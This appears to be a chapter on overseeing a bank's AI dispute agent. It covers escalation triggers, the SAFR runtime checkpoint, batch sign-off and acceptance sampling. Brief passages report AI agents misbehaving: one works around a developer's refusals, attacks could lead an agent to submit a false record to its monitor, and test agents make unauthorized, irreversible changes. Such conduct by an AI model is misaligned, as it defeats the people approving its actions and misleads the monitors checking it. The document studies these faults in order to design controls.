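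### Whether the software obeys the reviewer

A reviewer who catches an error prevents it only if the software then blocks the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) audited the approval steps in several kinds of agent software and found that a few publicly shared workflows carried out an action after a person had rejected it. Other software failed to carry out approved work after a pause. In a simulated bank, some approved transfers went through even though another payment had since used up the reserve on which the approval depended. The audit concentrated on situations likely to expose such faults, so it doesn't show how common they are.

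A rejection can also be too narrow. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then carried on with a different approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. If a dispute reviewer rejects a $150 credit, the agent shouldn't be able to post two $75 credits instead.

The unapproved transfers in Bank-World suggest that the control is safest in the payment or account system itself, which should hold each entry until it receives a valid approval for that exact amount and account. Before launch, the bank can reject a set of test payments and check the ledger, rather than the approval screen, to confirm that none posted.

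## What gets through when only flagged cases reach a person?

Under approval before execution, reviewers spend the same six minutes on a routine credit as on a doubtful refusal. Under exception-only escalation, they see only the cases that a trigger flags. Errors can then get through in flagged cases, if the reviewer misses them, and in unflagged cases, which nobody reviews.

### A checkpoint before each action

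*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR, describes how such a system could work. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published this white paper on 3 July 2026 together with eight companies, among them HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the system that would carry it out. The agent first has to submit a "governance envelope", a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Four components then deal with the request:

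1. The agent identity component checks the agent against a register, before anything else happens.
2. The controls repository supplies the rules that apply, such as the bank's policies, legal requirements and the customer's own instructions.
3. The disposition engine compares the proposed action with those rules and chooses an outcome.
4. The audit log records the decision in a form that shows any later tampering.

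There are four possible outcomes, shown here with examples from the invented dispute agent.

| Outcome | SAFR's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | Auto-execute | A $150 credit with a complete file |
| The action goes ahead, with a flag for later review | Observe | A $150 credit for a purchase at a shop new to the bank |
| The action waits for a person | Escalate | A $700 credit, above the $500 trigger |
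| The action doesn't happen | Deny | A credit to an account that doesn't belong to the claimant |

Fintech News Singapore explains that a bank can build the checkpoint into a new agent, or put a gateway in front of an existing one to intercept the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems more practical for a bank that bought its dispute agent from a software company.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that determine the outcome: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly a mistake would affect the customer, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the action is. The first four measure how much a mistake would matter, and only the last has much to do with whether the agent has made one. Triggers built on these factors should therefore catch serious errors better than common ones, and a wrong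 refusal of an ordinary $150 claim could easily go unflagged.

The envelope contains the agent's own account of its work, a weakness that maker-checker was meant to avoid. Boksic notes that the white paper itself warns of attacks that could make an agent submit a false but consistent record. He proposes comparing the envelope with a separate record of the agent's requests. His employer, Treblle, has an interest in this remedy because it sells software that records the traffic between computer systems, but the advice is sound because it gives the checkpoint a source other than the agent.

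SAFR isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't set out what supervisors expect, as Baker McKenzie (2026) points out. Some commentary gets this wrong. For example, *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance* (Singh, 2026) presents the checkpoints as supervisory expectations. MAS is preparing separate guidelines on AI risk and told Singapore's parliament in August that they will cover AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

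### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest way to flag a case is with a fixed rule. An ordinary program checks whether the claim exceeds $500, whether a document is missing, or whether the customer has had three disputes this year. It gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can read it. It can also repeat calculations. In Bank-World, a program that added up all the entries in a case could have exposed the fees that agents charged twice. But a rule catches only what someone thought of in advance, and a refusal based on the wrong purchase can satisfy every rule. People may also learn the $500 limit and keep their claims just below it.

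Anomaly scores measure how far a case departs from the usual pattern, for example in the amount, the time of day or the number of records the agent opened. They can flag a fault nobody foresaw, but they need a baseline of normal behaviour, which a bank that has just launched its agent doesn't have. A wrong refusal may also look just like hundreds of correct ones. Systematic errors are even harder to catch, because a mistake the agent has made every day since launch is part of the baseline.

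A third option is to have the agent report how sure it is and to send the doubtful cases to a person. This requires almost nothing extra, but it works only if the agent is less sure when it is wrong.

The bank can also have another language model read the file and send any disagreement to a person. Automated checks can work well against obvious dangers, as Anthropic's did in Claude Code. Subtler errors are harder to catch because two models working from the same documents can make the same mistake, as models from four companies did with Bank-World's supplier payments. When a rule determines the correct figure, a program that recalculates it from the source records is a better check than another model.

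A bank can combine all four triggers. It could apply its fixed rules first, since they are predictable and take little compute, then apply the other three to the cases that pass.

### Do language models know when they are wrong?

A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies, for example in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. The probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words aren't well calibrated without further work, according to *Escalation Paths for AI Agents*, a guide from the software consultancy MetaCTO. A model may assign a probability of 0.9 to the word "refuse" without being right 90% of the time.

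A confidence trigger works only if the agent is less confident in its wrong cases than in most of its right ones, which even good calibration doesn't guarantee. The dispute agent gets 1% of its 2,000 daily cases wrong, or 20 cases. If it reported 99% confidence in every case, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which cases to review.

Some of the clearest recent evidence is about a simpler ability, declining to answer instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. In autumn 2026 the rates ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

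| Model | Setting | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum effort | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the high-effort Carbon figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). If a dispute agent behaved as Astra did in this test, a trigger that relied on the agent to report that it lacked an answer would catch at most 41% of the cases the agent couldn't answer correctly. If the agent behaved as Argon did, the trigger would catch at most 96%.

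Knowing more doesn't make a model better at recognising what it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its guessing rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was therefore about 57%. The small model LFM3-1.7B had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, so a bank also needs to know how often its agent escalates cases it could have handled.

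Carbon guessed almost three times as often at the higher effort setting as at the lower one, so a bank that raises the effort to get better decisions could weaken such a trigger without noticing.

These rates don't carry over directly to disputes, because the test measures recall of facts from memory, whereas a dispute agent works from records and is more likely to go wrong by misreading or overlooking one. An agent that reads a figure but leaves it out of the calculation, as one did with the supplier payments, has no reason to report doubt unless it notices the omission. The best evidence for a bank would be the error rate in its own past cases at each level of the agent's stated confidence.

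Another approach is to look inside the model instead of relying on its answers. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, reports that the bank has built an experimental system that flags agents when they are about to do something risky. It might catch an agent that is about to break a rule, but a misread receipt would probably be harder to detect.

### How 11.6 of 20 errors escape

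Assume the dispute agent's triggers flag 10% of cases, or 200 a day, and that these contain 60% of the errors, or 12 of the 20. Reviewers catch 70% of those 12, so they stop 8.4 errors a day on average and miss 3.6. The other 8 are in the 1,800 cases that nobody reviews. In total, 11.6 errors a day get through.

If s is the share of errors that the triggers flag, the share of all cases that are wrong and still take effect is

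p × (1 − s × d)

where p is the error rate and d the catch rate, as before. This comes to 0.58% of cases, compared with 0.3% under approval before execution. The flagged share sets a ceiling on what reviewers can achieve. Perfect reviewers would stop 12 errors a day, still fewer than the 14 that ordinary reviewers stop when they see every case.

The bank can flag more cases by lowering the threshold, for example by sending claims above $300 to a person instead of claims above $500. The next table assumes that the triggers work reasonably well, so the most suspicious cases contain the most errors, and that the catch rate stays at 70%.

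| Cases flagged | Reviews a day | Errors flagged | Errors stopped | Errors escaped | Extra reviews for each extra error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 25% | 3.5 | 16.5 | 11 |
| 5% | 100 | 40% | 5.6 | 14.4 | 29 |
| 10% | 200 | 60% | 8.4 | 11.6 | 36 |
| 20% | 400 | 75% | 10.5 | 9.5 | 95 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 90% | 12.6 | 7.4 | 286 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 100% | 14 | 6 | 714 |

Each step down the table stops more errors, but each additional error stopped takes more reviews. Reviewers would probably stop fewer errors than the last rows show, since they tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare. If the triggers were no better than chance, the 10% of cases flagged would contain 10% of the errors, and reviewers would stop only 1.4 a day.

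The 60% is also an average over different faults, so it is fairly reliable for scattered errors but not for systematic ones. If all 20 errors came from the agent treating hotel deposits as final charges, the triggers would probably flag nearly all of them or almost none. A rule that sends every hotel dispute to a person would flag all 20. Without such a rule, all 20 could go unreviewed every day if the claims were small, the customers ordinary and the agent's confidence high.

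### Errors that leave no evidence

The bank's review figures don't include the 8 unflagged errors a day. They show how many flagged cases reviewers have read and how many they have corrected. With planted errors, the bank can also estimate how many errors reviewers missed in those cases. If a new fault added 80 errors to the 1,800 unflagged cases, the reviewers' queue would look the same.

Changes in the number of flags are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the bank replaces the model behind its agent, and the new one flags half as many cases as uncertain. The new model may be better at handling disputes, or it may be more likely to guess. A manager who sees only the shorter queue could mistake more guessing for an improvement.

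Complaints reveal some of the errors that were not flagged. A customer may object to a wrong refusal but has little reason to report receiving $150 too much.

### Sampling just below the threshold

Banks have faced the same problem in detecting money laundering. Software scans customers' transactions and raises alerts, investigators review the alerts, and the bank reports suspicious activity to the authorities. No bank can investigate every transaction, so each has to set a threshold for alerts, and laundering that falls below it may go undetected.

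One remedy is below-threshold testing. The bank samples cases that fell just short of an alert, has investigators examine them as if they had been flagged, and counts how many turn out to be suspicious. If many do, the threshold is too high.

U.S. Bank, a large American retail bank, ran such tests from 2007 until April 2012. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that enforces the rules against money laundering, the bank had set fixed limits on the number of alerts from its monitoring software. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested below the limits had led to a report of suspicious activity. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts.

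The bank stopped the testing instead. It had about 30 investigators, and one employee noted that the number of alerts they handled was "based solely on staffing levels". After a later re-examination, which mostly covered six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, the bank filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity missed because alerts were suppressed. FinCEN penalised the bank and fined its former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

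The same method would work for the dispute agent. According to the table, the next 200 cases below the 10% threshold contain 3 errors a day, an error rate of 1.5%. Reviewers could read 40 of these cases a day, which would add a fifth to their workload. After 20 working days they would have read 800 cases and found 8 or 9 of the roughly 12 errors in them. After adjusting for missed errors, the bank could estimate this band's error rate and compare it with the 6% among flagged cases. It could then decide whether stopping about two more errors a day is worth 200 more daily reviews. SAFR's "observe" outcome suits these cases because the credits go out on time and a person reads the files later.

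Below-threshold testing depends on triggers that rank cases. A bank with a $500 limit can easily sample claims between $400 and $500, but if an agent marks cases only as "certain" or "uncertain", the bank can't tell which ones were nearly flagged. The method also gives little information about errors far from the threshold. In the example, 5 of the 8 unflagged errors are among the 1,600 cases that looked least suspicious, and a systematic error by a confident agent would probably be there too. To find those errors, the bank has to sample randomly from all the unflagged cases.

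### The argument for escalation

The main argument for escalation is that it directs reviewers' limited time to the cases most likely to contain errors. In the example, reviewers read a tenth of the cases and stop 60% as many errors as they would if they read every case. Singh, who runs an AI consultancy, calls an agent that needs a person's signature for every action "a very expensive keystroke assistant".

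Reviewers may also do better work with a shorter queue. Among the flagged cases, 1 in 17 is wrong, compared with 1 in 100 among all cases. At six minutes a case, a reviewer encounters an error about every 100 minutes rather than every ten hours, which should make it easier to stay alert. The bank could also allow more time for each case. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 200 flagged cases would take 50 hours a day, a quarter of the time needed to spend six minutes on each of the 2,000 cases.

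Escalation could stop more errors than approval before execution. If 60% of errors are flagged and reviewers catch 70% of those, they stop 42% of all errors. If the same people caught fewer than 42% when they had to approve every case, escalation would stop more errors with a tenth of the reviews. Several of the experiments on human review found catch rates below 42%, although none tested bank staff. But flagged cases may be harder than average, especially if the agent chose them because the evidence was unclear, and reviewers might then catch fewer than 70% of the errors.

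The comparison depends heavily on the share of errors that the triggers flag. If that share were 30% instead of 60%, reviewers would stop 4.2 errors a day, and approval before execution would do better at any catch rate above 21%. A bank can't estimate its own share until it has checked some unflagged cases.

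## What does one signature on a batch establish?

Under exception-only escalation, most cases never reach a person. Batch sign-off requires a person to approve a list of every case before anything takes effect, but that person may not have read every file. The supervisor in the running example releases 300 disputes with one approval, and reading all the files at six minutes each would take 30 hours. If three of the 300 decisions are wrong and the supervisor opens five files at random, the chance of finding even one of the wrong decisions is only about 5%.

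### Counts, totals and limits

Banks released payments in batches long before they had AI agents. According to the FDIC, a US bank regulator, many US employers pay staff through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that processes payments in batches. A payroll clerk prepares a file with one entry for each employee, a manager approves the file, and the bank sends it on. End-of-day postings to a bank's own ledger work similarly, except that total debits must also equal total credits.

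An ACH batch contains payments from a single company and ends with a control record, according to Nacha's *ACH File Overview*. The record holds the number of entries, their dollar totals and a hash total, which is a sum used only to expose changes in the data. Under Amegy Bank's *General import requirements for NACHA files*, the software counts the entries, adds up the debits and credits separately, and adds up the routing numbers, which identify the receiving banks. All the results must match the control record.

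Banks also limit how much money a batch can move. They must set these limits for every company that sends ACH payments through them, according to the payments association EPCOR. The Federal Reserve's *FedACH Risk® Origination Monitoring Service* lets banks cap a company's cumulative debits and credits.

| Control | An error it can expose | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | A missing employee | One employee left out and another entered twice |
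| Dollar total | A salary with a misplaced decimal point | $100 too much for one employee and $100 too little for another |
| Hash total | A payment redirected to a different bank | A payment to the wrong account at the right bank |
| Limit | A batch ten times its usual size | Any error that leaves the total under the limit |

If the file passes all four controls, the approver knows that it has the expected number of entries, that its totals match and that it isn't implausibly large. The file could still leave out an employee, pay the wrong account or pay the wrong amounts. Rupawalla found that the wrongly divided $40,000 in Bank-World still added up.

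To catch even the errors in the middle column, the approver needs a total from an independent source, such as the employer's payroll system. If an AI agent prepares both the entries and the control record, a salary with a misplaced decimal point will appear in both, and the totals will match.

A batch can also be correct in every line and still be wrong because the bank has already sent it. On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's UK bank made about 75,000 payments worth £130 million a second time. *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (Harty, 2021) attributed this to a scheduling issue and reported that the extra money came from the bank's own reserves. Some of it went to accounts at rival banks such as HSBC and Barclays (Haine, *Santander sent £130m in accidental payments on Christmas Day*, 2021), so Santander needed other banks' help to get it back. It had recovered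 most of the money by February 2022 (Neville, *Santander profits soar but fraud remains a problem*, 2022).

If the second run repeated the first, its counts and totals would have been right. Software has to compare each batch with earlier ones to catch a repeat. The same applies to files from other banks. In November 2026 the South African bank FNB reversed duplicate card transactions that came from another bank's settlement file, as Moyo reported in *FNB reverses duplicate card transactions* (2026). The duplicates had appeared on customers' accounts over several days.

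### A $444 billion basket at Citi

A person can approve a batch total with a misplaced decimal point, even though that should be the easiest error to spot. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of shares in a basket, a set of orders that go out together. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which later fined the firm £27.8 million, describes what happened in its *Final Notice* (2024).

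The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, creating a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked the basket's value in only one field, which depended on a price feed that was down. The software substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected.

The next window showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were warnings that no trader could override, and these stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode all the others at once. The Bank of England, which also took action against the firm, found that traders could easily click through these warnings. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

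Other controls blocked or suspended most of the orders, and the trading software was selling the rest in small slices over the day. About ten minutes later, the trader saw in a separate system that the desk's exposure to the market was going the wrong way, and cancelled the basket a few minutes after that. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

Within two weeks Citi added a limit that cancels any basket above $4 billion, and cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. Its New York desk had had a basket limit since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have prevented the incident. The basket limit would still not catch a $58 million trade entered at ten times its intended size, because $580 million is well below $4 billion.

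This case involved no AI agent, and it wasn't maker-checker because the trader was approving their own entry. But the trader approved the entry with the right total on the screen, and a tired supervisor might do the same with an agent's batch. A limit on the total should therefore block the release instead of adding another warning. Selling slowly also reduced the loss. A bank could similarly release the first 30 of 300 credits and compare the ledger with what it expected before releasing the rest.

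### Checking a sample before signing

Manufacturers use lot acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a large delivery of parts without inspecting every one. The approver picks n items at random, checks each one fully, and accepts the batch if at most c are wrong. Otherwise the batch fails, and somebody has to check the rest or send the batch back. For the dispute agent, a full check means comparing the file with the source records, not just glancing at its line on the list.

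NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency, gives the mathematics. If a share p of a large batch is wrong, the probability of finding exactly k wrong items in the sample is

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The probability that the batch passes is the sum of these terms for every k from 0 to c. If the approver tolerates no errors (c = 0), only one term remains:

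(1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the batch is wrong, each sampled item is right with probability 1 − p, and the batch passes only if all n sampled items are right. With 50 checks, a batch with 1% errors passes about 61% of the time (0.99^50), and one with 5% errors passes about 8% of the time. With 300 checks, a batch with 1% errors passes about 5% of the time.

| Share of the batch that is wrong | Check 50, allow 0 wrong | Check 300, allow 0 wrong | Check 52, allow 3 wrong |
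|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 22% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 61% | 5% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 5% | 8% | Almost 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | 22% |

Each column traces an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance that a batch passes against its error rate. The curve starts at 100% for a batch with no errors and falls as errors become more common. More checks make it fall faster, while tolerating a few errors keeps it high for longer. Only a faultless check of every item could produce the ideal curve, which stays at 100% up to the highest acceptable error rate and then drops straight to zero.

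Any smaller sample risks failing a good batch or passing a bad one. To choose n and c, the bank has to decide which error rate it can accept, which it can't, and how often it is willing to be wrong about each. It can then solve for the plan whose curve runs through those two points. The plan in the last column, NIST's own example, almost never fails a batch with 1% errors but passes three quarters of those with 5%.

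These figures assume that the batch is much larger than the sample and that the approver notices every error. Batch size matters little for the dispute supervisor. If 3 of the 300 decisions are wrong, the batch would pass 50 checks with no errors allowed 58% of the time instead of 61%. Missed errors matter more. If the approver catches 70% of errors, p in the formula becomes p × 0.7, and a large batch with 1% errors passes 70% of the time after 50 checks and 12% after 300. With 5% errors and 50 checks, it passes 17% of the time, about twice as often as with a perfect approver.

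Failed batches add a lot of work. With a perfect approver, the batch of 300 would fail 42% of the time. If somebody read the other 250 files after each failure, a batch would take about 156 reviews on average, more than half the number needed to check every file.

If every item in a failed batch is checked and corrected, very bad batches end up clean because they nearly always fail. In NIST's example, the share of wrong items left after the whole procedure is highest, at 3.7%, when 6% were wrong to begin with. It would be higher still if reviewers missed 30% of errors.

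### What a failed sample reveals about the other cases

If each of the agent's decisions independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the files outside the sample are, on average, no worse in a batch that failed than in one that passed. A supervisor who reads another 250 of them after a failure should expect to find as many errors as in any other 250 files. When errors are scattered like this, the sample is a poor guide to which batches need a full check.

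Sampling is much more useful against systematic errors, because they make some batches far worse than others. If the agent starts to treat hotel deposits as final charges, and a tenth of the morning's claims are about hotel deposits, the batch's error rate rises from 1% to about 10%. A rule of 50 checks with no errors allowed would almost certainly reject such a batch, but it would also reject many ordinary ones. NIST's example plan would raise very few false alarms but would pass a faulty batch 22% of the time. The agent's 2,000 daily cases fill almost seven batches, and three faulty batches in a row would all pass about 1% of the time.

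Under the international standard for this method, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), inspectors also assess batches as a series. They tighten their checks when quality gets worse. After a run of good results they can take smaller samples, and the 2026 edition added a procedure for skipping some batches. ISO says the standard applies to records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so a bank could use it for an agent's decisions.

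The standard assumes that one producer makes all the items by one process. A bank that replaces the model behind its agent, or rewrites the agent's instructions, has arguably changed the process. It should then return to normal checks even if the last 50 batches were good.

A pass doesn't certify the individual cases. NIST stresses that the main purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. The supervisor could truthfully sign that 50 named files were checked and none was found wrong, but not that the other 250 customers got the right decision.

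### When batching helps and when it hurts

Batching works best with similar items, because the approver can compare them side by side. A supervisor who sorts the 300 disputes by type of merchant might see that the agent refused all 12 hotel claims and paid most of the others. Someone who read the same 12 refusals on different days, among hundreds of other cases, could easily miss the pattern. With payroll, software can compare each salary with last month's and list only the changes, which might leave the manager 15 lines to read instead of 300.

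It also helps if the work has a natural cut-off. Employees expect their pay on a certain day, so an entry that is ready on Monday can wait until Wednesday for approval without delaying anyone's pay, as long as the file meets the bank's payment cut-off time.

Mixed batches are harder to test. Suppose the 300 disputes are 270 simple credits, all correct, and 30 refusals, three of them wrong. The error rate is 1% overall but 10% among the refusals. A random sample of 50 would include only about five refusals and would miss all three errors 58% of the time. Checking all 30 refusals would take fewer reviews and show the supervisor every error. ISO similarly tells users to apply its standard separately to each production process.

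Sampling is least likely to catch a bad item when there is only one in the batch. Fifty random checks in a batch of 300 would miss it 83% of the time. If the item is dangerous because of its size, such as a $15,000 credit in a list of $150 ones, the supervisor can sort by amount, read every large item and sample the rest. Sorting won't help find a $150 credit to the wrong customer, because its amount looks normal.

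Batching also delays disputes, which arrive one at a time. If disputes come in evenly from nine until noon, they wait an hour and a half on average before the supervisor starts. One person then takes another five hours to do fifty checks, and all 300 customers wait until the last check is finished.

Smaller batches shorten the wait but need more checks in total, because the chance of catching a bad batch depends mainly on the number of files the supervisor checks rather than the share of the batch. If the supervisor checks 50 files and misses no errors in them, a batch of 300 with 5% errors still passes about 6% of the time. To match that rate with three batches of 100, the supervisor would have to check 42 files in each, or 126 in all.

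## What can checking a sample after execution find?

Sampling after execution can prevent harm in the sampled case only if the bank can reverse the action, whereas a supervisor who finds a wrong decision in a batch before execution can still hold the batch back. Sampling also covers very few cases. The dispute agent makes 20 ordinary errors a day in 2,000 cases. If reviewers read 40 of those cases each day, they will notice one of the errors every three or four days.

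Correcting those few cases would hardly justify spending $200 a day on reviews. The better reasons are to estimate how often the agent is wrong and to find unknown faults. An estimate needs randomly chosen cases, while a search for faults can focus on cases where they seem most likely, so reviewers have to split the 40 files between the two.

### How many cases to read

Discovery sampling means reading enough random cases that at least one error will probably be among them, if errors are as common as some chosen rate. The bank can take the formula for a batch that passes with no errors allowed, (1 − p)^n, and find the n that brings it down to 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of including at least one error:

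(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At an error rate of 1% the answer is 299 cases, and at 0.1% it is 2,995. The same formula appears in OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. The handbook gives these sample sizes:

| Error rate | 90% chance of including an error | 95% chance | 99% chance |
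|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 3% | 76 | 99 | 152 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |

As with batches, the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of cases, but it does depend on how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the cases they check, the required sample rises from 299 cases to 427.

By the same arithmetic, an agent can pass a test before launch and still do damage later. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models simulated customer service and IT support tasks, repeated each task many times, and looked for unauthorized, irreversible changes. No task produced such a change on every run. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, made one in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a single test run would have missed it 84% of the time. An auditor would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.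 Khurdi designed the tasks to produce intermittent damage, so the results don't show how common it is in real work.

### What a clean sample proves

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of size n, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, follows from the formula above because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

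Finding no errors in one day's sample of 40 files is therefore compatible with an error rate as high as 7.5%, or 150 wrong cases a day. After 20 days without a detected error, or 800 files, the limit falls to just under 0.4%, or about 0.5% if reviewers miss 30% of the errors in the files they read. Only checking every case could establish that there are no errors, as the OCC reminds its examiners.

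When a sample contains errors, it gives a less precise estimate of the overall error rate than it seems to. In one of the handbook's examples, examiners find two faulty loans among 29, which is 7% of the sample, but the rate among all the loans could be as high as 20% at the same level of confidence. If the dispute reviewers noticed six errors in 800 files, the bank's best estimate, after allowing for the errors they missed, would be about 1.1%, with a 95% range of 0.4% to 2.3%. After a month of sampling, the bank would therefore be unable to tell whether its agent's error rate was half the assumed 1% or double it.

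A rough estimate can still help the bank decide how much to let the agent do alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts grade a sample of pilot answers. The organisation then picks the rule that releases the most answers without review, subject to a limit on the error rate among them. The method also caps the probability of choosing a rule that breaks this limit. The experts must grade answers that the rule would release, which for a bank with exception-only escalation are the unflagged cases.

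### How long a new fault goes unnoticed

Now suppose that an update introduces a systematic error that spoils 0.5% of the dispute agent's cases, or 10 a day, on top of its usual mistakes. Each random check has a 0.5% chance of landing on a spoiled case, and the reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing, so one check exposes the fault with probability 0.35%. With 40 checks, the chance of spotting it on a given day is

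1 − (1 − 0.0035)^40 = 13%

The mean wait is 1 divided by that chance, or about 7.6 days, by which time about 76 customers have the wrong outcome. Reviewers would find the fault within five days half the time, but about 6% of the time they would still not have found it after 20 days and 200 wrong outcomes.

| Share of cases the fault spoils | Spoiled cases a day | Chance of spotting it each day | Mean wait | Cases spoiled by then |
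|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.8% | 36 days | 72 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 13% | 7.6 days | 76 |
| 1% | 20 | 24% | 4.1 days | 82 |
| 5% | 100 | 76% | 1.3 days | 132 |

The number of spoiled cases, shown in the last column, depends little on how common the fault is. A rare fault takes longer to find but spoils fewer cases a day, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The number is roughly 1 divided by the product of the sampled share and the catch rate, here 1/(0.02 × 0.7), or 71. It is higher for common faults because the bank learns of them only at the end of a day. By the same formula, the bank has to read about 7% of cases, or 143 a day, if a new fault is to affect no more than about 20 customers on average.

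Reading the sampled files promptly matters as much as sample size. If reviewers read each file a week late, the fault in the example would affect another 70 cases, almost as many as it did during the search.

These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, 70% is an average over many kinds of error, and a new fault may be much harder to detect. If reviewers noticed only 20% of the cases it spoiled, because the mistake was visible only in the source records, the mean wait would be about 25 days and the number of spoiled cases about 255. Second, the figures depend on the reviewer recognising that one wrong file is part of a pattern. About two thirds of the errors found in the sample would still be the agent's ordinary ones. If the bank corrects the first spoiled case as a one-off and investigates only when it sees a second, the wait roughly doubles to 15 days. OCC tells examiners to look for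 a common cause even when errors at first seem isolated, which is good advice for a bank's own reviewers too.

### Where to aim the sample

A stratified sample divides the cases into groups, called strata, and takes a set number from each. Suppose the agent refuses 200 claims a day and pays 1,800. The next table shows how long reviewers take on average to find the same fault, which spoils 10 cases a day, depending on where the fault is and which files they read.

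| Where the fault is | 40 from all cases | 20 refusals and 20 credits | 40 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 200 refusals | 7.6 days | 2.0 days | 1.3 days |
| Among the 1,800 credits | 7.6 days | 13.3 days | Never |

The same figures would apply if the bank introduced a new model gradually, with the new version handling 200 cases a day and the old one 1,800. Reading the newest version's cases first is sensible because a change is an obvious source of new faults. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes more frequent and intensive monitoring for AI systems that change. But faults can also appear without a new version, for instance when a merchant changes the format of its receipts, and a bank that reads only the newest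 version's cases will miss such faults in the others.

Uneven sampling distorts the estimated error rate unless the bank corrects for it. Reviewers who check 20 refusals and 20 credits a day will check 400 of each in 20 days. If 20 of the refusals and 2 of the credits are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 2.75%. But each sampled refusal represents 10 refusals, and each sampled credit represents 90 credits. Weighting the results accordingly gives an estimated error rate of 0.95% for all cases.

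In a risk-weighted sample, a case's chance of selection rises with a risk score, such as the size of the claim or the agent's stated doubt. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this on 342,035 decisions by a conventional classification program, of which 0.44% were wrong. When the decisions were grouped by predicted outcome and model version and also sampled by risk score, 500 checks estimated the true error rate as precisely as about 3,160 random checks. The same 500 checks matched about 1,285 random ones with grouping alone and about 2,090 with the score alone.

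Weighting a sample by a bad score can make the estimate less accurate. On a small breast cancer dataset, weighting by the score did slightly worse than plain random sampling. The problem is errors in cases that the score marks as safe. If a case with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection is sampled and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 1,000 wrong cases, and the estimate rises sharply. Weighting can't correct for errors in cases that had no chance of selection.

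Other schemes appear to save less. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers having a language model grade everything while people concentrate on the groups it grades poorly. This reduces the number of human reviews by at most 12.9% compared with spreading them evenly.

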